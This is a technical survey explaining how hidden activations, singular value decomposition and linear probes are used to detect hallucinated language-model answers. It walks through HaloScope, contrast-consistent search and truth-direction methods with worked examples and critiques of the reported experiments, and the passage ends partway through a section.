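# Latent-subspace methods for telling truthful from hallucinated language-model answers

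## Hidden activations, hallucination labels and singular vectors

Large language models sometimes give fluent answers that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to detect them uses only the text, by asking the model the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree. Latent-subspace methods instead use the numbers that the model computes while it produces an answer. A researcher records those numbers as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, picks a few directions in that space, and guesses from the point's position along them whether the answer is truthful or hallucinated.

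Such a detector needs only one answer per question and no search engine, and some versions need no labelled examples. It needs access to the model's internals, so in practice either the model's weights must be public or the model's owner must run the detector.

### One vector per token and layer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers. At every token position a transformer keeps a vector, an ordered list of d numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then works on the position by itself. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the vector after layer ℓ as a running sum:

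h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a score for each possible next token.

A hidden activation, or hidden state, is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Its length d ranges from 2,048 in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version, according to *Grounding Probes* (2026). A 20-token answer from a model with 32 layers produces 640 activations, and most detectors use one of them.

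The simplest way to use it is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden activations. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled answers sets w and b. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far the activation lies along it.

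Researchers also train probes with several layers of their own, which can learn curved boundaries. *Grounding Probes* argues that a multilayer probe may compute the answer itself, which makes its success weaker evidence of what the activation already held. The extra layers also seem to help little here. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared linear and multilayer probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the multilayer probe rarely won by more than one percentage point.

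### Which token, which layer

Methods usually take the activation at the last token of the answer. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the last position is the only one that can reflect the whole question and the whole answer. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), a method that starts from unlabelled answers, runs the question and answer through the model together and keeps the activation at the final token. The activation at the end of the question cannot distinguish a right answer on one try from a wrong answer to the same question on the next, because it is identical both times.

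Researchers use the last token more by convention than because it works best. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes at several positions, including the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the probes' AUROC, a ranking score on which guessing gets 50%, rose from 71% at the last token to 85% at the answer words for Mistral-7b-instruct. For Llama-3-8b-instruct, it rose only from 81% to 83%. Finding the answer words also requires another call to a language model, which is one reason researchers still use the last token.

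Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, attribute the final token's weakness to models repeating themselves, contradicting themselves or going off topic late in an answer. They therefore stop at the end of the first sentence, whereas *Grounding Probes* averages the activations over all tokens of the response.

The best layer varies, although the folklore is that middle layers work best. On LLaMA-2-7b-chat, HaloScope did best at around layers 8 to 14 of 32. Aiersilan's probes peaked at layers 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral models, but at layers 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) puts its probe at 95% of the depth by default. Wang and colleagues found that the best layer came before the last in every case they plotted, but its depth varied a good deal between models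 and data sets.

Du and colleagues suspect that the final layers do worse because training tunes them to predict the next word. Wang and colleagues similarly hypothesize that late layers bring back surface details of the wording. Researchers commonly choose the layer by trying several on a small labelled validation set, as Orgad and colleagues did.

### What counts as a hallucinated answer

Papers on detection often use "hallucination" for three different things: an answer that is false, an answer the model had no basis for, and an answer that a labelling rule marks as wrong. An answer can easily fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

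*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When asked for the latest Summer Olympics, the model answers Tokyo, 2021. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but Bang and colleagues don't call it a hallucination because the training data supports it. Their example of an answer without a basis is a model's description of the stock at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. An answer without a basis can also be true, since a model that guesses a birth year will sometimes be right. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is true but contradicts the evidence in the prompt.

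In the Tokyo case, the model's weights did not change when the Paris games opened, so the same question and answer still produce exactly the same activations. The answer has gone from true to false, but no method that uses only activations could detect the change. The activations could, however, in principle reflect whether the model had some basis for its answer.

Experiments need thousands of labels, so researchers usually have the model under study answer questions that come with reference answers, and label each answer by comparing it with the reference. They seldom check the facts independently.

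ROUGE-L, the oldest of the common comparisons, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the sequence has m words, the answer a words and the reference r words, the score is 2m/(a + r). *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists papers that use a cut-off of 0.3 for accepting an answer and others that use 0.5. If the reference is "Hartford" and the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", one word matches and the score is 2/(6 + 1) = 0.29, so a correct answer counts as hallucinated under either cut-off.

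BLEURT scores the similarity of two texts with a trained neural network rather than by matching words. Du and colleagues count an answer as truthful when its BLEURT score against the reference exceeds 0.5.

Newer papers often prompt another language model, the judge, with the question, the reference answer and the answer being tested, and use its verdict as the label. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, such as "I don't know". The paper then drops the abstentions, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) counts them as hallucinations and *CHORD* (2026) counts them as correct.

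A judge also needs a rule for what to penalise. If the model adds that Hartford lies on the Connecticut River, the addition is true but absent from the reference. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two rules: one rejects anything the reference does not support, and the other rejects only what contradicts the reference or is factually untrue. They had people label 900 answers by the second rule, and the automatic labels often differed from the human ones. In experiments on subspace methods, a hallucinated answer is therefore one that the experimenters' rule marks as wrong, and a detector's score measures how well it agrees with that rule.

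### AUROC

A detector gives each answer a score, with higher scores meaning a greater risk of hallucination. Researchers mostly evaluate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. AUROC equals the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random truthful one.

A detector might give two hallucinated answers risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three truthful answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one hallucinated and one truthful answer. The 0.9 is higher than all three truthful scores, and the 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than 0.6. The detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 83%.

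Random scores get 50% on average, and a perfect ordering gets 100%. A result far below 50% is still informative, because reversing the scores turns 20% into 80%, but one needs labels to know that the scores should be reversed.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not determine the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector above would catch one hallucinated answer, miss the other and wrongly flag one truthful answer. The expected AUROC also does not depend on how common hallucinations are, so when they are rare, most of the answers that a high-AUROC detector flags can still be truthful.

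### Centring, singular vectors and projection

A linear probe gets its direction from labels. Singular value decomposition (SVD) gets directions from the activations alone.

Collect the activations of N answers, all from the same layer and the same kind of token position, as the rows of a matrix F with N rows and d columns. Then centre them: subtract the average activation from every row, so that the middle of the cloud of points sits at the origin. SVD factorises the centred matrix as

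F = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, none of them negative, and U holds the position of each answer along each direction, up to a rescaling. The leading singular vector v₁ solves a maximisation problem:

v₁ = the unit vector v for which Σᵢ (fᵢ·v)² is largest

Here fᵢ is the centred activation of answer i, and fᵢ·v is how far it lies along v. The largest possible value of the sum is σ₁². The next vector, v₂, maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to v₁, and each later vector does so among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Because the activations are centred, σⱼ²/N is the variance along vⱼ, and these directions are the principal components.

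Du and colleagues also describe v₁ as the line through the origin that best fits the points. The two descriptions are equivalent because, by the Pythagorean theorem, each point's squared distance from the origin is its squared projection onto the line plus its squared distance from the line. The distances from the origin are fixed, so the line that maximizes the sum of squared projections also minimizes the sum of squared distances from the line.

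In an example with four answers and d = 2, the average activation is (20, 10), and SVD of the centred activations gives v₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and v₂ = (0.71, −0.71).

| Answer | Activation | After centring | Position along v₁ | Position along v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (24, 12) | (4, 2) | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| B | (22, 14) | (2, 4) | 4.24 | −1.41 |
| C | (18, 6) | (−2, −4) | −4.24 | 1.41 |
| D | (16, 8) | (−4, −2) | −4.24 | −1.41 |

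The squared positions along v₁ add up to 72 and those along v₂ to 8, so the singular values are √72 ≈ 8.5 and √8 ≈ 2.8, and v₁ accounts for 90% of the variance. Projecting A onto v₁ alone keeps (3, 3) and discards (1, −1). The signs are arbitrary, since −v₁ fits as well as v₁. Without centring, the leading direction would lie within one degree of the line from the origin to (20, 10) and would mostly describe the cloud's overall location, which is the same for every answer.

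If A and B are the hallucinated answers, position along v₁ separates them perfectly from C and D. If A and C are hallucinated, v₁ doesn't help, because each end has one hallucinated and one truthful answer, but v₂ separates them. If A and D are hallucinated, neither direction helps by itself. The SVD is the same in all three cases because it ranks directions only by variance and doesn't use the hallucination labels.

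The arithmetic is the same for real activations, but the matrix is larger. Researchers keep the k leading directions, and Du and colleagues tried k from one to ten. Projecting onto this subspace describes each answer by k numbers and discards the rest of the activation. *Grounding Probes* uses the same step before training a linear probe, which then has k + 1 parameters to fit instead of d + 1, and this helps when labels are few. But the probe cannot recover the difference between truthful and hallucinated answers if that difference lies mostly outside those k directions.

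A direction of large variance need not have anything to do with truth. Answers also differ in length, topic, how hedged they are and whether they give a name or a date, and any of these differences could account for the first few directions. Du and colleagues assume that most answers are truthful and that hallucinated ones lie farther from the centre, where they would pull v₁ towards themselves. That is a claim about how language models behave, and the algebra neither supports nor refutes it.

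## Finding the hallucination subspace from unlabelled answers

A probe needs labels, so somebody has to check a large number of answers, and then check new ones for each new model. In their conference slides, Du and colleagues call labelled data costly to prepare and hard to adapt. Unlabelled answers take almost no extra work to collect, because a deployed model produces them as people use it. They also come from the same model as the answers the detector will later judge. Du and colleagues presented HaloScope, their method for training a detector on unlabelled answers, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024.

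Experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that it helps to train on the same kind of answers as those being tested. One older method they tried, contrast-consistent search (CCS), also works without truth labels. It trains a classifier to give a statement and its negation opposite truth values. CCS had a higher AUROC with the model's own answers than with human-written ones in seven of eight comparisons, by one to seven percentage points.

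### The mixture model

HaloScope treats a collection of unlabelled answers as random draws from a mixture of two distributions:

P_unlabelled = (1 − π) P_true + π P_hal

The unlabelled question-answer pairs come from a mixture of two distributions, P_true for truthful pairs and P_hal for hallucinated ones. The mixing ratio π is the share of hallucinated answers. Statisticians call this mixture the Huber contamination model and use it for data in which an unknown share of the measurements is bad. The algorithm has no access to π or to labels showing which distribution each answer came from.

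The equation holds, for some π, for any collection of answers that could in principle be sorted into truthful and hallucinated ones. Because it is so general, it cannot be used alone to sort them. Swapping the names of the two distributions and replacing π with 1 − π leaves the mixture unchanged. Du and colleagues therefore also have to assume that hallucinated answers are a minority and lie farther from the centre.

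### The score along one direction

The algorithm centres the last-token activations of N question-answer pairs, all from one chosen layer, and computes the SVD of the resulting N×d matrix. In the simplest version, it keeps only the leading singular vector v₁ and gives answer i the membership score

ζᵢ = (fᵢ·v₁)²

where fᵢ is the centred activation. A high score means that the answer is probably hallucinated.

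Squaring gives the same score for v₁ and −v₁, so the arbitrary sign of v₁ doesn't matter, but it also discards which side of the centre an answer lies on. In the four-answer example of the previous section, A and B lie at 4.24 along v₁ and C and D at −4.24. If A and B are hallucinated, position along v₁ separates the two groups perfectly, but the membership score does not, because it is 18 for all four answers. HaloScope therefore works only if hallucinated answers lie farther from the centre along v₁ than truthful ones.

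Hallucinated answers can have higher membership scores than truthful ones when they are in the minority. Suppose that ten answers lie on a line, with eight truthful ones at position 0 and two hallucinated ones at position 10. The average position is 2, which is closer to the truthful answers because there are more of them. Centring moves the truthful answers to −2 and the hallucinated ones to 8. Their membership scores are the squares of these positions, 4 and 64, so any threshold between those values sorts the answers correctly.

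The same arithmetic explains why v₁ might point towards the hallucinated answers. The sum of squared positions along this line, which v₁ maximises, is 8 × 4 + 2 × 64 = 160, and the two hallucinated answers contribute 128. A small group of distant points can account for most of the variance, and v₁ will point towards that group unless another difference among the answers produces a larger sum. In their slides, Du and colleagues give the same reason for choosing v₁.

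### An earlier version for images

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAL, a method for finding images that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. SAL also starts with an unlabelled mixture, and scores each image by the squared projection of its gradient onto a leading singular vector. The gradient describes how the classifier's weights would change if it trained on the image.

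On CIFAR-100, a standard image benchmark, SAL had a false positive rate of 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for the closest earlier method. A theorem also shows that, under assumptions that include enough data and a large enough model, the average projection of the unfamiliar images has a positive lower bound, while that of the familiar images is close to zero.

However, SAL has a clean set of labelled images from the known classes. It subtracts the average gradient of these images, so the familiar images centre on the origin whatever the mixing ratio is. It can also set its threshold so that, say, 95% of the clean images fall below it. HaloScope has no set of answers known to be truthful, so it has to subtract the average of the mixture, which moves towards the hallucinated answers as π grows, and it has to set its threshold another way. Du and colleagues give no theorem for HaloScope, so the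 claim that hallucinated answers lie farther out rests on the experiments.

HaloScope's most direct evidence is a plot of membership scores for LLaMA-2-7b-chat at layer 14 on TyDiQA-GP, a reading-comprehension data set. HaloScope describes the separation between truthful and hallucinated answers as reasonable. But it also gets its best results on TyDiQA-GP, by a wide margin, so the plot is weak evidence for how well the scores separate answers on harder data sets.

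### Several directions, a threshold and a classifier

The full score uses k singular vectors instead of one:

ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ (fᵢ·vⱼ)²

where j runs from 1 to k and σⱼ is the singular value of direction vⱼ. Dividing by k does not affect the ranking once k is fixed. The weights σⱼ do affect it, since they make the leading directions count for more.

Directions with larger singular values contribute much more to the score. The squared positions along vⱼ average σⱼ²/N, so multiplying them by σⱼ makes that direction's average contribution σⱼ³/N. In the four-answer example, σ₁ is three times σ₂, so v₁ contributes 27 times as much to the average score as v₂. Without the weights, it would contribute nine times as much. When the singular values fall quickly, the later directions therefore have little effect on which answers score highest, with or without the weights.

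HaloScope then applies a threshold T. Answers with ζ > T form a set of suspected hallucinations, and the rest form a set of suspected truthful answers. Both sets contain some misclassified answers.

Finally, HaloScope trains a classifier g to tell the two sets apart. The classifier is a small neural network with two layers and 1,024 units in between. Ideally, training would minimise the sum of two error rates:

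(share of suspected truthful answers with g ≤ 0) + (share of suspected hallucinations with g > 0)

Error rates change in jumps, which gradient methods cannot use, so Du and colleagues replace them with a smooth approximation. For a new answer, the detector computes g from the activation and converts it into a truthfulness score between 0 and 1:

S = eᵍ / (1 + eᵍ)

At this stage the detector no longer needs the SVD or the threshold.

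A classifier trained on the guesses can improve on the score that produced them. The score depends only on k numbers, while the classifier receives the entire activation and can use differences that lie outside the k directions. The classifier can also average over wrong guesses if the errors are roughly random, but not if they are systematic. For example, if long answers lie far from the centre whether or not they are true, the suspected hallucinations will mostly be long answers, and the classifier will learn to flag length.

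### The 2024 experiments

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on four question-answering data sets. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat after 8pm. They also used 9,960 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 7,983 questions from CoQA and 3,696 from TyDiQA-GP. CoQA and TyDiQA-GP supply a passage that contains the answer. They tested the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2-chat and the 6.7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OPT. All four models date from 2022 or 2023, so the results are best read as findings about older models.

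For each data set, HaloScope set aside a quarter of the questions for testing and 100 for validation, and treated the model's answers to the rest as unlabelled. TruthfulQA is small, so this left only 512 unlabelled answers and about 205 test answers. The table gives the AUROC of HaloScope and the best competing method in each case, for the two smaller models.

| Model | Data set | HaloScope | Best competitor |
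|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | TruthfulQA | 78.64% | 67.95% (CCS on the model's own answers) |
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | TriviaQA | 77.40% | 75.96% (lexical similarity) |
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | CoQA | 76.42% | 74.70% (lexical similarity) |
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | TyDiQA-GP | 94.04% | 80.38% (CCS on the model's own answers) |
| OPT-6.7b | TruthfulQA | 73.17% | 63.91% (CCS on the model's own answers) |
| OPT-6.7b | TriviaQA | 72.36% | 71.49% (SelfCheckGPT) |
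| OPT-6.7b | CoQA | 77.64% | 71.23% (length-normalised entropy) |
| OPT-6.7b | TyDiQA-GP | 80.98% | 75.28% (SelfCheckGPT) |

The last three kinds of competitor sample ten answers to each question. Lexical similarity measures how much the answers' wording overlaps, SelfCheckGPT uses a separate model to check whether they support or contradict the main answer, and length-normalised entropy uses the token probabilities from the model that generated them. HaloScope won all eight comparisons, but its lead on TriviaQA was only about one point, so its main advantage there is that it generates one answer instead of eleven.

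HaloScope's results were similar or better with larger models, reaching 80.37% on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-13b-chat and 82.41% with OPT-13b. It also outperformed CCS on tasks other than question answering. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, HaloScope scored 79.37% on sentences from generated biographical articles, compared with 76.79% for CCS, and 75.84% on summaries, compared with 71.36%.

To compare HaloScope with training on labelled data, Du and colleagues gave every answer in the unlabelled collection its true label and trained a classifier on the result. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, this classifier reached 81.04%, compared with HaloScope's 78.64%. If labels guessed from the geometry work nearly as well as real ones, there is little reason to collect real labels. This is probably the strongest single result in favour of the unsupervised approach.

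The 2.4-point gap is uncertain because the test set has only about 205 answers. At that size, the standard error of an AUROC near 79% is roughly three percentage points by the usual formula, and more if one class is rare, so the gap could easily have been zero or five points. When Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different random split, HaloScope scored 76.39% on TruthfulQA and about 95% on TyDiQA-GP. It still led CCS by 11 points on TruthfulQA, so that result is much more secure.

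The paper also calls the supervised score an upper bound, which is too strong. That score comes from a classifier trained on 512 labelled answers, and more labels, or a classifier better suited to so few examples, might improve it. The result supports only the narrower claim that, on this data set and at this sample size, replacing real labels with HaloScope's guesses lowered the score only slightly.

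The labels in all these comparisons come from BLEURT. When the experimenters switched to ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5, HaloScope fell to 74.16% on TruthfulQA but remained ahead. Perplexity, which is based on the probability the model assigned to its own answer, fell from 56.77% to 42.62%, while lexical similarity rose from 55.69% to 67.78% and overtook it.

In these experiments, the unlabelled answers stood in for a deployed model's output, but they all answered questions from one benchmark in one prompt format, and the test questions came from the same benchmark. Real user logs mix trivia with code, translation, advice and small talk, so the largest differences among their activations might well be between kinds of request. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes HaloScope as a chapter, leaves to future work how to train a classifier that still works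 when the unlabelled and test data differ.

### Which parts of the method matter

Most of the ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, use TruthfulQA, TyDiQA-GP or both. Du and colleagues varied k, the number of directions, from one to ten and found that a moderate value worked best. They conclude that a few directions capture more of the difference than v₁ alone. In SAL, by contrast, using several singular vectors had little effect.

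Removing the singular-value weights lowered the AUROC only slightly, which fits the arithmetic above. Adding up the scores from all layers, instead of using the best layer alone, lowered the AUROC much more, by 6 to 13 points.

| Score | LLaMA-2-7b-chat, TruthfulQA | LLaMA-2-7b-chat, TyDiQA-GP | OPT-6.7b, TruthfulQA | OPT-6.7b, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, best layer | 78.64% | 94.04% | 73.17% | 80.98% |
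| Unweighted, best layer | 77.24% | 90.26% | 71.72% | 80.18% |
| Sum over layers | 65.82% | 87.62% | 62.98% | 70.03% |

The location within a layer from which activations are taken also matters, at least for OPT. With LLaMA-2-7b-chat, the activation after the whole layer worked best. With OPT-6.7b, that activation gave 68.95% on TruthfulQA and 75.72% on TyDiQA-GP, while the output of a weight matrix inside the layer gave 73.17% and 80.98%. Du and colleagues write that they used this comparison to choose the location for their main experiments, and the best figures from it reappear in the main results. If the comparison used the test questions, as the matching numbers suggest, then the OPT results are somewhat optimistic. With OPT's activation after the whole layer, HaloScope would have been nearly level with SelfCheckGPT on TyDiQA-GP.

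In the sample-size experiment, AUROC changed unevenly as the number of unlabelled TruthfulQA answers increased. It was 73.34% with 100 answers, 76.09% with 200, 75.61% with 300, 73.00% with 400, 75.50% with 500 and 78.64% with all 512. These differences more likely come from the particular sample, the training run and the settings chosen on the validation set than from the amount of data, although Du and colleagues read them as a slight decline when data are scarce. The last 12 answers can hardly have added enough information to raise AUROC by three points, and 400 answers did no better than 100. The variation is larger than the gap between HaloScope and the supervised classifier.

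With LLaMA-2-7b-chat, the trained classifier did better on all four data sets than the membership score used directly. Another experiment helps show how much of HaloScope's success comes from this training. Du and colleagues trained the same classifier on guesses from other methods, using the same validation set to choose the threshold. One of these methods was semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups. In the table below, the figures for direct use come from the main experiment with LLaMA-2-7b-chat.

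| Source of the guesses | TruthfulQA, used directly | TruthfulQA, with classifier | TyDiQA-GP, used directly | TyDiQA-GP, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.17% | 65.98% | 73.89% | 77.06% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 52.95% | 57.38% | 48.79% | 52.47% |
| CCS on the model's own answers | 67.95% | 69.13% | 80.38% | 82.83% |
| HaloScope's membership score | – | 78.64% | – | 94.04% |

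Training a classifier improved every method by one to four points. HaloScope still led by more than nine points on both data sets when every method had a classifier, so the classifier alone does not explain the lead. On these two data sets, the membership score, computed at a well-chosen layer, gave better guesses than the alternatives did. There is no comparable test on TriviaQA and CoQA, where the original lead was small.

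### The 100 validation pairs

HaloScope claims in its published abstract that the method needs no extra data collection or human annotation. But Du and colleagues chose three settings, the layer, k and T, using a validation set of 100 question-answer pairs. Finding the settings that detect hallucinations best requires knowing which of those 100 answers are hallucinated.

The labels affect the result only through this choice, because the classifier is trained on examples other than the 100 pairs, and the labels on those examples are guessed. BLEURT can compare the 100 answers with reference answers automatically, so nobody had to read them. However, somebody had to write the reference answers, and a company that wanted to run HaloScope on its own users' questions would need to obtain some.

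The 100 labelled answers can affect HaloScope's results a lot, because they are used to choose the layer, k and T. LLaMA-2-7b-chat has 32 layers, so ten values of k give 320 combinations even before T is considered, and the layer ablation shows that a bad choice hurts detection considerably. On TruthfulQA the labelled answers are a sizeable share of the data, about one for every five unlabelled answers. On TriviaQA there is about one for every 74, so it is more natural to call HaloScope unsupervised there.

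Labels could also have shown whether high scores indicate hallucinated or truthful answers. The published algorithm treats answers scoring above T as suspected hallucinations, on the assumption that hallucinated answers are the distant minority. If the proportions in the ten-answer example were reversed, with eight hallucinated answers and two truthful ones, the truthful answers would score 64 and the same rule would put every answer in the wrong set.

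A validation set would reveal the mistake, because the AUROC would be well below 50%, and one could then reverse the rule. In the paper, Du and colleagues do not say whether they ever reversed it or kept the direction fixed throughout. Anyone relying on the label-free claim would need to check this in the released code. The re-implementation in the benchmark by Li and colleagues tries both directions and keeps the one with the higher AUROC on labelled training answers.

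A few labels are enough to choose the direction of the score, because there are only two options. With 50 truthful and 50 hallucinated answers, an uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%, give or take about six points, so a score whose true AUROC is 75% will almost never look reversed. Without labels, the choice depends on the assumption about π and the geometry. If that assumption fails, the score ranks answers backwards without any warning, and an AUROC of 75% becomes 25%.

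HaloScope could run without labels if one fixed a middle layer and a small k in advance, flagged a set share of the answers with the highest scores, and trusted the assumed direction. Du and colleagues do not report such a run, so their experiments don't show how close it would come to the 78.64%. They also don't report a probe trained directly on the 100 validation pairs, which would show whether the unlabelled answers add anything to the labels HaloScope already uses. As published, HaloScope needs few labels rather than none. The argument that it saves money on labelling mostly holds, since 100 labels are cheap. The argument about adapting to new models is weaker, because the best layer differs between models and a new model may need another labelled set.

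Some later methods explicitly require a few labels. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) starts with a small set of labelled examples and then adds unlabelled answers to it.

### Other procedures under the same name

Later papers that compare other methods with HaloScope don't always run the algorithm described above. The version by Li and colleagues averages the activations over tokens, uses the final layer by default and drops the singular-value weights. It uses the training labels to choose how many directions to keep, up to 15, and replaces the two-layer classifier with logistic regression, a linear probe.

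*SpanUQ* (2026) also averages activations over tokens at the last layer, reduces them with principal component analysis, and fits a logistic regression on about 17,000 training responses. Its description of HaloScope includes no membership score or guessed labels, which makes this version a supervised probe on a subspace. It may well detect hallucinations better than the original, but it does not test the idea that hallucinated answers lie far from the centre. By default, neither version uses the middle layers that worked well for the original.

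The version in *PARALLAX* (2026) differs even more from HaloScope. It scores an answer by its reconstruction error, the part of the activation left after removing the projection onto the leading directions, whereas HaloScope scores the projection itself. In the four-answer example, answer A has a squared distance of 20 from the centre, 18 of it along v₁, so its one-direction membership score is 18 and its reconstruction error is 2. An answer very far from the centre along v₁ alone would have the highest membership score in the collection and a reconstruction error of zero.

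## Finding a truth direction from labelled or paired examples

SVD gives the same directions whichever answers are hallucinated, so HaloScope needs an assumption about geometry to connect its scores with truth. Labels provide this connection directly. The mean-difference direction δ is the average activation of the hallucinated answers minus the average activation of the truthful answers.

Pairs also make the difference between true and false answers easier to isolate. A true and a false answer to the same question share a topic and much of their wording, so subtracting the activations of one from those of the other helps remove the effects of both.

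### Contrast pairs

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the older method that HaloScope outperformed. CCS works on yes-no questions. For "Are cats mammals?", it appends "Yes" to one copy of the question and "No" to another, and records an activation for each, φ⁺ and φ⁻. One of the two answers must be true, but CCS has no label to show which.

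The two texts also end in different words, and that difference is much the same for every question. To remove it, Burns and colleagues centre the two groups separately: they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every φ⁺ and the average "No" activation from every φ⁻. They then train a linear probe, which gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two statements are true, by minimising the average over all questions of

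[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero.

A simpler variant without a loss function subtracts the two centred activations for each question and takes the top principal component of the differences. Burns and colleagues found that this often recovers the truth direction too. It is the closest precursor to HaloScope's SVD, which uses single answers instead of pairs.

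A little algebra shows when the variant can work. Write the difference for question i as

φ⁺ᵢ − φ⁻ᵢ = s + yᵢt + noise

where s is the effect of the wording, t is the effect of truth, and yᵢ is 1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. Separate centring subtracts the average difference, s + ȳt, and leaves (yᵢ − ȳ)t plus noise. If "Yes" is correct half the time, ȳ is zero and the truth difference keeps its full strength. If "Yes" is correct 90% of the time, the variance due to truth falls to 36% of that, and if it is always correct, centring removes the truth difference completely. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their data sets, which one can only do with labels.

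Averaged over ten data sets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction that made them choose each answer equally often. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7%, about 12 points more than CCS. Labels also raised the CCS score a little, because the loss does not determine which end of the probe's direction means "Yes", and Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on each test set.

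CCS stayed accurate when the model's own answers got worse. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that centring contrast pairs removes their most prominent difference, the final "Yes" or "No", but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Contrast pairs therefore narrow the search for a truth direction but don't guarantee finding one, and a few labels are still useful for checking the result.

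### Mean differences and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labels from the start. They wrote simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", ran them through LLaMA-2 models, and subtracted the average activation for the false statements from that for the true ones. The resulting vector points in the opposite direction to δ as defined here, but it separates true from false statements equally well.

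Marks and Tegmark chose the token position by experiment. They prompted the model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the output moved towards TRUE. Replacing activations over the statement's last word and full stop had a large effect, which suggests that the model stores information about the whole statement there.

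A direction that works for one kind of statement can fail for another. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain such failures with two directions. A general truth direction g points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. A polarity-sensitive direction p points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

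True and false affirmative statements therefore differ by g + p, and true and false negated statements differ by g − p, up to a common scale. A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements learns g + p. How well it does on negated statements depends on the product of the two directions:

(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

If g and p have equal length, the product is zero and the probe fails on negated statements. If p is longer, the probe ranks them backwards. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that in LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles in middle layers and aligned in later ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes the problem, because p cancels out of the mean difference and only g remains.

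*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared directions for recognising true statements with directions for recognising false ones in 16 models, and found that they were not exact opposites. A single axis might therefore lose some information.

TTPD, the two-direction classifier built by Bürger and colleagues, did poorly on longer reasoning. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find the steps where a model introduces an error. TTPD had an AUROC of 58% to 68% on three models, while SAPLMA, a multilayer probe, reached 82% to 91% with the same labels. Reasoning steps seldom come as clear affirmative and negated versions of a claim, so a method designed around that distinction is less useful for them.

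### What subtraction removes

Suppose that an activation is the sum of a part c due to the question and a part due to the answer. The two answers in a pair share c, so it cancels when one subtracts:

(c + hallucinated part) − (c + truthful part) = hallucinated part − truthful part

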